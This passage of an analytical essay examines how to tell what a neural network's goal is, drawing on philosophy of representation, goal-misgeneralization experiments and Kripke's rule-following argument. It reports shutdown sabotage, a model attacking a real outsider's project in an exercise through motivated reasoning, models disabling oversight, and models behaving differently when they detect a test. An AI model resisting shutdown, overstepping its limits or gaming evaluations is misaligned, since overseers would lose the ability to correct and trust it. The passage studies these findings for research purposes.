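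The theory gives no answer for the corridor agent until experiments on the network's internal workings show what the network is sensitive to. Its state represents the end wall if its choice of action depended on the wall and the coin's picture made no difference, or a round yellow shape if that shape drove the choice. The theory can therefore distinguish between properties that always occur together, but only by using a fact about the mechanism in addition to the history of rewards.

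The main problem with Neander's theory is that it allows so little error. When a healthy frog snaps at a speck of mud, the theory counts the frog's visual state as correct, since the speck was small, dark and moving. Papineau thinks this conclusion rests on a mistaken assumption that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy animal misrepresent. The theory also covers only sensory states. As Millikan points out, a thought about tomorrow is never caused by tomorrow. The same is true of thoughts about any outcome an agent has yet to bring about, so Neander's theory can be used to identify what a network detects but needs an addition before it can be used to identify the network's goal.

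### Functions that come from learning

Evolution did not shape the corridor agent directly, so theories that let learning create functions fit it more naturally. Dretske appealed to learning because of the problem of what his magnetic bacteria represent. Giving them a light sensor as well as magnets would not solve it, because their inner state could then mean "magnetic north or reduced light". But if a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, no fixed list of nearer causes covers everything the state is for, and only the distant thing remains as its content.

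If the coin looked the same in every corridor, the agent had only one route to it, and Dretske's condition gives no reason to prefer "coin" to "yellow patch". Varying the coin's color and shape during training would add routes. Once the weights stop changing, however, the network can't add any more, so the list of pictures it responds to is fixed. The condition also gives no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end, since both are distant things.

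Philosophers have also objected to the condition because it seems to rule out error in senses that work from birth, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning does not even make misrepresentation possible, which was its purpose.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, puts more weight on outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the theory, a system has representations when it meets three conditions:

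- It produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilized that outcome. (Deliberate design can take the place of this condition.)
- It does so by means of internal parts that carry information about its surroundings or mirror their structure.

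A plant fails the test of robustness if it closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, and barely passes if it also closes them when the light changes.

The corridor agent reached the coin from many starting images, past pits in many places, and feedback stabilized this behavior. Getting the coin is therefore a good candidate for what Shea calls a task function. Reaching the right-hand end was just as robust, but it led to reward only because the coin was there. Getting the point was also robust, and the feedback depended on it directly, so the chain from coin to reward still contains more than one candidate.

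One advantage of the theory is that it doesn't require a clean division into producers and consumers, which few networks have. Critics object that its conditions are too weak, since many plants and bacteria seem to meet them. It also resembles Millikan's theory closely enough that it may share the problem of assigning contents that are too specific. Only uninfected flies ever benefited a frog, but it is hard to believe that the frog's signal means "uninfected fly". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no information about infection, so the visual system cannot have the function of reporting it.

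### From what a state says to what it is for

Most of these theories explain states like beliefs, which can be correct or incorrect, but a goal is more like a desire, which can be satisfied or unsatisfied. We can know that a signal means "coin to the right" without knowing whether the agent is trying to reach the coin, avoid it or use it to get something else.

Millikan treats desire-like representations separately, saying that they represent what the systems that use them are supposed to bring about. She also recognizes states that describe a situation and direct action at once, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations. The corridor agent may have only states of this kind, with a single signal meaning both "coin to the right" and "go right". It would then have no separate desire.

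Papineau explains beliefs in terms of desires. The content of a desire is the effect that selection favored it for producing. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and some belief together send a person to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, since that would make the trip succeed.

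A desire for food leads to eating, then to nourishment, then to surviving and having children. Selection favored all of these effects, so it is again unclear which one the desire is for. Papineau replies with Neander's idea that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump, so it has done its job even if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if the stomach then malfunctions.

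On this account, the corridor agent's goal would be the coin rather than the reward. If the scoreboard broke and the coin added no point, the fault would be in the scoreboard. The account would therefore favor describing the agent as a saint rather than a reward-seeker, without any new test.

The rule may not pick out the coin, though. Pressing the button to move right is an even more immediate effect, and whether it counts depends on how one divides the network into parts. Papineau once argued that the frog's signal had no single content, because it could belong equally to a prey-catching, a prey-swallowing or a prey-digesting system. He now holds that it belongs to the prey-catching system, because one finds the signal only when one divides that system into its parts. He also doubts that frogs have desires at all, since separate channels guide their hunting, their avoidance of obstacles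 and their escapes. A network with a heuristic policy may be like the frog in this respect.

Some desires never had a chance to be useful. Critics mention a man's wish to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, which has no history of selection, and a wish for sunny weather, which cannot make the weather sunny. Papineau could answer that once simple desires and beliefs have contents, their concepts can combine into new desires that selection never favored.

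This exchange bears on schemers. A schemer aims at power that it will have only after training, so training never rewarded it for getting that power. If a network's goal had to be an outcome that training selected for, schemers would be impossible by definition, which is no evidence that they won't arise. The theory can allow for schemers if recombining concepts can produce new goals, but then a goal need not appear anywhere in the training history. That makes the history a weaker guide to the goals of the models that people worry about most.

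### Whether gradient descent is selection

All of this assumes that training selects. But gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights, works on a single network, without a population of competing variants or any reproduction.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, grants that the analogy between learning from feedback and evolution is imperfect but thinks the important part holds, which is that in both processes a feature persists because of its earlier effects. Persisting in this way is not enough to give a feature a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Learning from feedback has more in common with natural selection than the leak does. It builds up complex adaptations, lets a system reach outcomes robustly, and itself has a purpose that evolution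 or a designer gave it.

It is harder to say which parts of a network have functions. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I*, a dialogue about interpretability research, suggests asking what training optimized a pattern of activity for. If training optimized the pattern to respond to horses, then it is wrong when a cow at night triggers it. A commenter doubts that training puts pressure on single components at all, because a network could recognize objects perfectly with parts that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", provided it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Gradient descent does calculate a separate change for each weight, but that change depends on all the other weights. So a part's contribution may make sense only in combination with the rest.

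Butlin argues that even if training gives networks functions, only some kinds of training give them goals. A heart has a function but no goals. The same is true of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 that was trained by supervised learning. For each picture, the training procedure compared the network's answer with the correct label and adjusted the weights. AlexNet's answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for its effect on what came next.

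In reinforcement learning, actions change what the agent meets next. Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the algorithm calculates an error and moves the estimate in its direction:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ the discount factor, s′ the new situation and a′ the best action there. In the earlier corridor, with start A, middle B and the coin one step beyond, suppose that γ = 0.9, every estimate begins at zero, and the algorithm moves each estimate halfway toward its target. The first time the agent steps from B to the coin, the error is 1, so the estimate for stepping right at B rises to 0.5. The next time it steps from A to B, it receives no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for stepping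 right at A rises to 0.225. The agent comes to favor that step because of the reward it makes possible later.

Butlin counts a system as an agent with goals when its outputs result from learning that is sensitive in this way to what they lead to. Several verdicts follow:

- A network that can no longer learn still has goals, because its earlier learning explains what it does now.
- A network that learned by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement-learning agent has no goals, even if it behaves identically.
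- A language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals, because in training its predictions did not affect the text it saw next.

Developers now commonly train models further with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and Butlin's reason for the last verdict does not apply to those models.

The account is better for identifying which systems have goals than for identifying what those goals are. It explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward over an episode, and this explanation applies to anything shaped by reinforcement learning. A saint, a reward-seeker and a schemer with the same training would all have the goal of greater reward on this account. Butlin does not intend it to describe having a goal in mind, or to separate goal-directed behavior from habit. So it does not show that the corridor agent is a reward-seeker in Carlsmith's sense, or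 which of the candidate goals the agent would pursue when they call for different actions.

### Identical weights with different histories

Making goals depend on history has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on the standard theories his states have no functions and are not about anything.

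Millikan and Neander accept this. They compare it with the discovery that water is H₂O, after which a liquid that merely looks like water does not count as water. Papineau says that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, and concedes that the theory would be false if one existed. According to Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea holds that a new Swampman has no settled contents at first but can gain them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. A network with fixed weights could not gain them in that way.

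Ordinary machine training can produce a version of this case. Suppose one game gives a point for touching the coin and another gives it for reaching the right-hand end. In every training corridor, the agent does both at the same moment. If two training runs, one on each game, start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, the two networks will get the same pictures and rewards and end up with identical weights. On a theory like Millikan's, on which a goal depends on what made past actions succeed, one network has the coin as its goal and the other has the right-hand end, even though they will do the same thing in every corridor. Neander's theory avoids this result, since both networks are sensitive to the same features.

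Papineau's appeal to the actual world works less well here, because anyone with a computer could produce this pair. Unlike Swampman, both networks have a history, so the pair doesn't refute the claim that everything with representations has a history. But it does show that if goals are defined by history, two networks can have different goals even when their future behavior is the same. Including history in the definition therefore doesn't help anyone predict what a network will do.

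Training history can still be useful as evidence. Papineau notes that people trying to work out how a mechanism works nearly always need to consider what its parts are supposed to do, and he compares this to taking apart a watch. He calls this a practical point rather than one of principle. The record of which outcomes earned reward suggests which candidate goals to consider, even if it does not determine which is correct.

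Some philosophers try to define functions without appealing to history. Timothy Schroeder bases them on self-regulation. A state represents prey, for instance, if the system would correct the state whenever it failed to match the presence of prey. Bence Nanay bases them on what would contribute to an organism's survival and reproduction. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) argues that all such theories face a dilemma because they rely on dispositions, meaning what a system would do under certain conditions.

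If the conditions are the system's actual ones, its states lose their content too easily. A blindfolded person's visual system cannot correct its states, so on Schroeder's theory those states would stop representing anything, even though people can have visual images in the dark. The natural reply is that a blindfold only hides the disposition to correct them, just as plastic wrap keeps a sugar cube from dissolving without making it insoluble. But this reply requires saying which conditions are standard, which is easy for a sugar cube. Hundertmark argues that the standard conditions for a visual system are those in which everything works as designed, and that for living things design means past selection. The theory would then depend on the history it was meant to avoid.

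The same dilemma arises for the corridor agent. Suppose its goal is the outcome toward which it would correct its course. If we consider what it would do in its actual conditions, it loses its goal whenever the screen freezes. If we consider standard conditions instead, someone has to decide whether a corridor with the coin in the middle is standard. Counting only corridors like those in training makes the goal depend on history again, and leaves the coin and the right-hand end tied. Counting the new corridor as standard makes the right-hand end the better answer, but this choice needs a justification that does not already assume the agent's goal. Hundertmark allows that someone might specify standard conditions that do not depend on history, but thinks that defenders of these theories still need to do so.

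*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) instead derives the functions of AI systems from human intentions. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded, and its internal parts have the function of contributing to that. The parts can have this function even if the engineers don't understand them. On this view, the minerals that make Roman concrete resist seawater had a function in it, although the Romans knew nothing about them. The proposal is useful for studying why a model fails at the job people have given it. But its standard for failure is the users', so the function it assigns can differ from the model's goal. A schemer that people use as a helpful assistant would have the function of helping them, even though it had a different goal.

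## Testing the network where the candidate goals disagree

None of the theories of function reliably predicts what the corridor agent will do when the coin and the right-hand end are in different places. An investigator can find out by moving the coin. Moving it creates a separating test, a situation in which two candidate goals predict different behavior.

### Building the test

Before running the agent, the investigator picks two candidate goals and works out what the agent would do if it had each one. Suppose the coin lies on a ledge halfway along the corridor. An agent whose goal is the coin should climb to it, and one whose goal is the right-hand end should run past. But "the right-hand end" could mean touching the end wall or getting as far right as possible. Separating those requires another situation, such as a corridor whose end wall the agent can walk through.

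| Candidate goal | Coin on a ledge halfway along | End wall the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Climbs to the coin | No prediction if there is no coin |
| Touch the end wall | Runs past | Stops at the wall |
| Get as far right as possible | Runs past | Walks through and keeps going |

The test is informative only if the agent can do what each candidate goal requires. An agent that has never met a ledge may want the coin but be unable to climb. The investigator can test its climbing in a corridor where the only way forward is over a ledge. It is harder to check whether the agent still recognizes a coin in an odd place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally suggest counting a model as capable of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there with little training compared with learning from scratch.

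The investigator also needs to know how often an agent would get the coin by accident, which Langosco and colleagues measured by making the coin invisible. The weights have to stay fixed during the test, because otherwise the agent could learn a new goal from it. The investigator also needs to repeat the test across several corridors and training runs, since a single odd one can mislead.

### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

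In CoinRun, the game behind the corridor example, the agents mostly ran past the coin when it was moved, though they missed it slightly less often than an agent blind to coins would have. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a few of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Running right still earned the reward in nearly every level, but it was no longer a perfect substitute for getting the coin.

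Such a small share is not always enough. The same researchers trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents also went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the training instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large. Varying the position also separates only the candidate goals that differ in position. Moving a coin around does not show whether an agent is seeking the coin, something round or something yellow, because the coin is round and yellow wherever it is placed.

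Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun agents pursued instead of the coin by letting them walk through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which favors the goal "as far right as possible" over "touch the wall". But the critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just short of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those estimates. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned to track different things, even though the same training process produced both.

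A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, which requires keys, but never for collecting the keys themselves. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

### Keeping the skill

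Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced it with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept losing reward, even though its own past reward was one of its inputs.

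For comparison, they turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. An agent in that state has lost its skill, so its behavior is poor evidence of any goal. The agent that followed the bad partner still steered well around obstacles, so its behavior fits the goal "follow the partner" and not "visit the spheres in the right order." The test may not rule out reward as the goal, because the agent may have wanted reward without having learned to abandon a partner when the reward turned negative.

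A goal can also lie between two candidates. In another of their games, agents collected apples for reward while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. When tested in 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. But they did not ignore the apples, so their behavior fell between "shields always first" and "shields only when there are monsters". Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, was enough to correct this behavior.

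Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, did something similar with arithmetic. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask the user for. It handled one or three unknowns well, but when given a sum with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. But the behavior could equally be a habit of opening with a question, with no goal that the model would fail to achieve by answering at once.

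### Telling a goal from a habit

Animal psychologists separate goals from habits through outcome devaluation, which means making an outcome worthless to an animal and seeing whether the animal still works for it. In a 1981 experiment by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then made one kind repellent by pairing it with a drug that made the rats ill. When the rats were later given the lever again, with no pellets delivered, those that had been put off the pellets they had worked for pressed less than those that had been put off the free ones.

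The lever had to be empty during the test because, if pellets had still come, the rats could have learned on the spot that pressing brought something nasty. Without pellets, they had to combine their memory of what the lever used to bring with their knowledge that it was no longer worth having. The free pellets were a control, showing that illness alone does not explain the drop in pressing. Adams later found that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing out of habit, even after their pellets had lost their value.

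A devaluation test for the corridor agent might start in a small room where collecting a coin loses the agent a point. Training continues there until the agent avoids the coin. The investigator then fixes the weights and puts the agent back at the start of an ordinary corridor, with the coin too far away to appear on the screen. If the agent no longer runs, its running depended on the value of the coin. If it runs as before, either it runs out of habit or its goal was something else, such as reaching the right-hand end. The investigator would have to devalue that goal in turn.

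Training in the room changes the same weights that produce the running, so the agent might stop running simply because the extra training damaged it. This problem applies only partly to rats. Training a copy of the agent to avoid some other object in the same room would show how much damage to expect.

The experiment can be easier with a language model, because changing the instructions or the situation may be enough to make an outcome worthless.

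### Changing only the random seed

In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The agent seems to prefer color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a smaller maze, which cut the computing time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. Within each set of agents, they varied only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. They measured preference and skill separately. Trained agents took about four steps on average to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96, so a long average showed that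 an agent had lost its skill. An agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so they counted choosing one object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

Most of the first 100 agents preferred the gem to the red line, as expected. When the line was green instead of red, most of the agents kept their skill, but many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. Neither "yellow" nor "line" explains this split.

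Their proposed explanation is that the agent receives the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. In later tests on a black background, agents divided roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. This choice accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line in the original test. The link is fairly strong but weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected, and a few agents fit no simple explanation.

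So a test between "yellow thing" and "line" can clearly favor one even when neither is right. Nobody had listed "whatever shows up in the green grid" as a candidate.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If about one run in 500 produces such an agent, someone who checks 20 runs has a 96 percent chance of seeing none, and it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. You can learn what a particular network does by testing it, but to show that a training method produces a certain goal, you need many training runs, which they consider infeasible for the largest models.

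### Training on the same answers under a different instruction

The same answers can teach a language model different things depending on the instruction that comes before them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, or trained it further, on a small set of simple math questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both traits and showed them on unrelated questions too.

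The researchers then put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, without changing the answers, and tested the resulting model without that instruction. It replied in English, still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals. With GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals, but this did not happen with a smaller model.

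During training, "speak Spanish" and "do what the instruction says" predicted the same answers. They predicted different answers once the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training doesn't have to change its general tendencies much. Someone who had seen only the answers and not the instructions could not have predicted the difference.

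A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found much the same with answers that were both playful and brief. When the instructions during training asked for brevity, the unwanted trait, the model kept almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. The method seems to depend on the instruction bringing out the trait. In several setups in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to do so, possibly because the model refused harmful requests.

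Tan and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment, a more serious problem in which models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and the models still learned to write insecure code. A similar-sounding instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code had no such effect.

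The broad misbehavior could still return if a later conversation began with "You write insecure code", even though that sentence had not appeared in training and is not an instruction to be malicious. A model that behaves well under the usual instruction may behave badly under another, so a test to distinguish between candidate goals has to vary the instructions as well as the task.

### Self-preservation or an unfinished task

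Palisade Research's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that would have kept them from finishing a simple task. One candidate goal is to stay running for its own sake. Another is to finish the task, which requires staying running. Both goals predict sabotage when the shutdown would come before the task is finished.

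Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers separated the two in a similar setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch a series of math problems and submit the answers, and partway through it learned that fetching the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as complying only if it fetched that problem at once, which is a strict standard, since saving its work first counted as a failure. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

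- With no advance warning, it complied 7 percent of the time.
- Told beforehand that a shutdown might come and that it should allow it, it complied 84 percent of the time.
- Told that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.
- Told in addition that its operators would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, it still always complied.

In another version, they restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers. The model complied every time. This works like outcome devaluation. Once the answers are in, staying on no longer helps with the task, but a model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have a reason to do so.

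These results make it much less likely that a strong drive to survive explains the sabotage, but a model could still have a weak one, since it might prefer to stay on and still put instructions first. The behavior also depends on how the instructions are worded and where they appear. Palisade's own clearer instructions did not eliminate the resistance, and the models it tested were, surprisingly, less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. Resistance can be harmful even when it serves a task, because a model with almost any unfinished goal would have the same reason to avoid being turned off.

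### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person who had no part in the exercise. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. It may have aimed to complete the exercise within its limits and made a mistake about who was real, or it may have aimed to complete the exercise regardless of who was affected.

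Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, distinguished between these explanations by replaying the episode in a simulation. They took the model's running summary of its work from just before the attack, added information showing that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue. If the model had simply been mistaken, the attacks should have become rarer as the evidence grew, but they did not, and with 16 additions the model still attacked in every sample.

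The evidence did change what the model said. About four additions to the evidence were enough that, when the researchers stopped the model and asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Other models showed a smaller gap between what they said and what they did.

But "complete the exercise at any cost" does not fit the results perfectly either. When the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited the attack, the model went ahead in only 3 of 25 samples. It mostly obeyed an explicit ban but ignored facts from which it could have inferred the same ban. Järviniemi and colleagues call its behavior a form of motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid arguments it gave about the maintainer supported the conclusion that let it continue. They think the motive was probably to complete the task,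 but say their evidence is indirect, partly because they had no details of the model's training. The results would also fit a set of separate habits, one for answering questions about harm and another for working through a long task.

### How tests mislead

**A lost ability can look like a new goal.** Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the original maze, shrinking the agent's picture made the line invisible about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent that cannot see the line will go to the gem regardless of which it prefers. The first agent they trained after correcting this also preferred the gem, so the original finding held up, even though the original test had not established it.

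A model that lacks the opportunity to attack can also look restrained. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to carry through an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 did so 60 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, rather than harm or the limits of the exercise. This result is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back if attacking were easier.

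**Anecdotes can be mistaken for evidence of motives.** *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would come up by chance. Herbert Terrace eventually recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

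Summerfield and colleagues see similar gaps in some experiments on AI. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. When the model disabled an oversight mechanism, it may have been scheming or obeying a forceful instruction, and researchers need a control condition to tell which. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough. In one study they review, a planted hint often made models change their answers, but the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20 to 30 percent of cases.

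**A model may suspect that it is being tested.** In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, but when asked afterward, it recognized the test 45 percent of the time. Newer Claude models attacked far less but suspected a test much more often. They may have better goals or be better at noticing tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

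Suspicion can also have the opposite effect, since a model that believes nothing around it is real might do things it otherwise would not. GPT-6 Astra attacked 32 percent of the time, but in 89 percent of its runs it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated. One response is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced test runs that models could not reliably tell from real use.

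### What good behavior in a test identifies

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned the problem of suspicion into a theorem. It describes a model by a hypothesis θ, which covers how the model behaves in every possible interaction. Each hypothesis gives a policy

π_θ(a | h, z)

This is the probability of action a, given the interaction so far, h, and a signal z. The signal is anything the model can detect that correlates with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. A model is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on such a signal, even a weak one.

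A test produces data D, and P_θ(D) is the probability of that data if hypothesis θ is true. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under the test if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D the test could produce

The theorem states that when models can be evaluation-aware, good behavior in a finite set of tests identifies only a class of hypotheses that all predict that behavior, not a single hypothesis. For example, one model might always comply, while another complies only when z indicates a test. If z does so in every test, the two models produce identical data, and no number of further tests of the same kind will distinguish them.

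The result assumes that the tests are finite, that the investigator sees only behavior, that the model has some signal of whether it is being tested, and that the possible policies include conditional ones. If the signal is unreliable, tests can reveal more. For example, if the second model has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each test for real use, and always misbehaves when it does, its chance of passing 300 independent tests is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. But a more cautious model that misbehaves only when it sees something that never appears in tests would pass all of them.

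Even without evaluation awareness, finite testing leaves several policies consistent with the results, as the count of corridor policies showed. Random sampling is the usual statistical remedy, but evaluation awareness undermines it. If an investigator draws 1,000 situations at random from real use and finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only if the model behaves in the sample as it does elsewhere. If the model can recognize the sample, the bound applies only to situations that look like tests.

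Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was in a test. Its behavior changed when the prompt only implied this. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a policy, though the example does not show that it often does. The theorem does not require any intent to deceive. Tests cannot distinguish a model that behaves well because it overfitted to their format from one that is hiding another goal, so both belong to the same class. Tests can still expose bad behavior and put a limit on how common it could be under the conditions tested. The theorem concerns inferring a policy from a record of behavior, and leaves open whether passing every possible test would settle the goal. Santos-Grueiro argues that narrowing the class further would require information beyond the model's inputs and outputs, such as what happens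 inside it.

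## Kripke's challenge to what a test shows

An investigator who ran every possible test on a network would know its whole policy. Saul Kripke's argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) suggests that even this might not settle what the network's goal is, because someone has to decide which results are successes and which are mistakes. Kripke's own example is a person doing addition.

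### 68 + 57

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit like this, so the exact number doesn't matter.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic then tells you that the right answer was 5, because by "plus" you have always meant another function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The skeptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but questions whether you meant addition by "plus". Every sum you have worked so far fits both addition and the skeptic's alternative function.

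Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes two conditions that this fact has to meet:

- It must fix the right extension. That is, it must pick out addition rather than quaddition, and so determine the correct answer to every sum, including sums you have never considered.
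- It must show why 125 is the correct answer for you to give, and not just the answer you happened to give.

Philosophers disagree about how much the second condition demands. Some think that meaning something by a word puts the speaker under an obligation, while others think it only makes some uses correct and others incorrect. The weaker reading is enough for goals, since a goal only has to make some outcomes count as failures by the system's own standard.

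Your past answers cannot be the fact in question, because they fit both functions. You might reply that you were following an instruction, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The skeptic can then say that by "count" you meant "quount", which differs from counting only for heaps larger than any you have met. Any further instruction explaining "count" could be reinterpreted in the same way. Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism* that saying to yourself "I mean plus, not quus" doesn't help either, because the skeptic can ask what you meant by those words.

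Kripke concedes that it may be impossible to refute the view that meaning plus is a basic state of mind that nothing else explains, but he finds it mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that already covers infinitely many sums. He also rejects appeals to how you would answer if asked and to the simplicity of addition.

### More than doubt about the future

Kripke's argument is easy to confuse with ordinary doubt about induction, the practice of inferring future cases from past ones. Someone who has watched the corridor agent take a thousand coins may still wonder whether it will take the next one. Watching the agent in the next corridor will answer that question, because it is about what the agent will do.

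Kripke's skeptic asks for a fact that makes it true that you meant plus, not for a prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the skeptic grants that your memory is perfect and your arithmetic is sound, and lets you cite any fact about your behavior or your mind. If you still cannot find a fact that makes it true that you meant plus, the skeptic concludes that there isn't one. In this report's terms, the skeptic concludes that your meaning is indeterminate, not merely underdetermined by the evidence.

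Kripke regards this conclusion as intolerable and self-defeating. If nobody means anything by any word, then the skeptic's own words mean nothing. His solution appeals to agreement within a community of speakers.

The same conclusion is much easier to accept about a neural network, because the claim that no fact makes the corridor agent a coin-seeker would still be meaningful if it were true. So even a philosopher who is certain that the argument fails for people can't assume that it fails for networks.

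### Machines that break down

In a long footnote and a 1984 lecture, Kripke answered the objection that machines escape the problem because anyone can open up a calculator and see that its circuits add. The lecture is the main source for *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016).

One difficulty is that real machines have limited memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length, but it can multiply them only up to a certain length. We could say that the machine is carrying out an ideal program with no such limit, but physical machines do this imperfectly, since they occasionally make mistakes and eventually stop working. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as giving the product for numbers below some enormous number N and zero otherwise. If N is larger than any number anyone will ever give the machine, we cannot tell from its answers whether it is multiplying or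 nultiplying.

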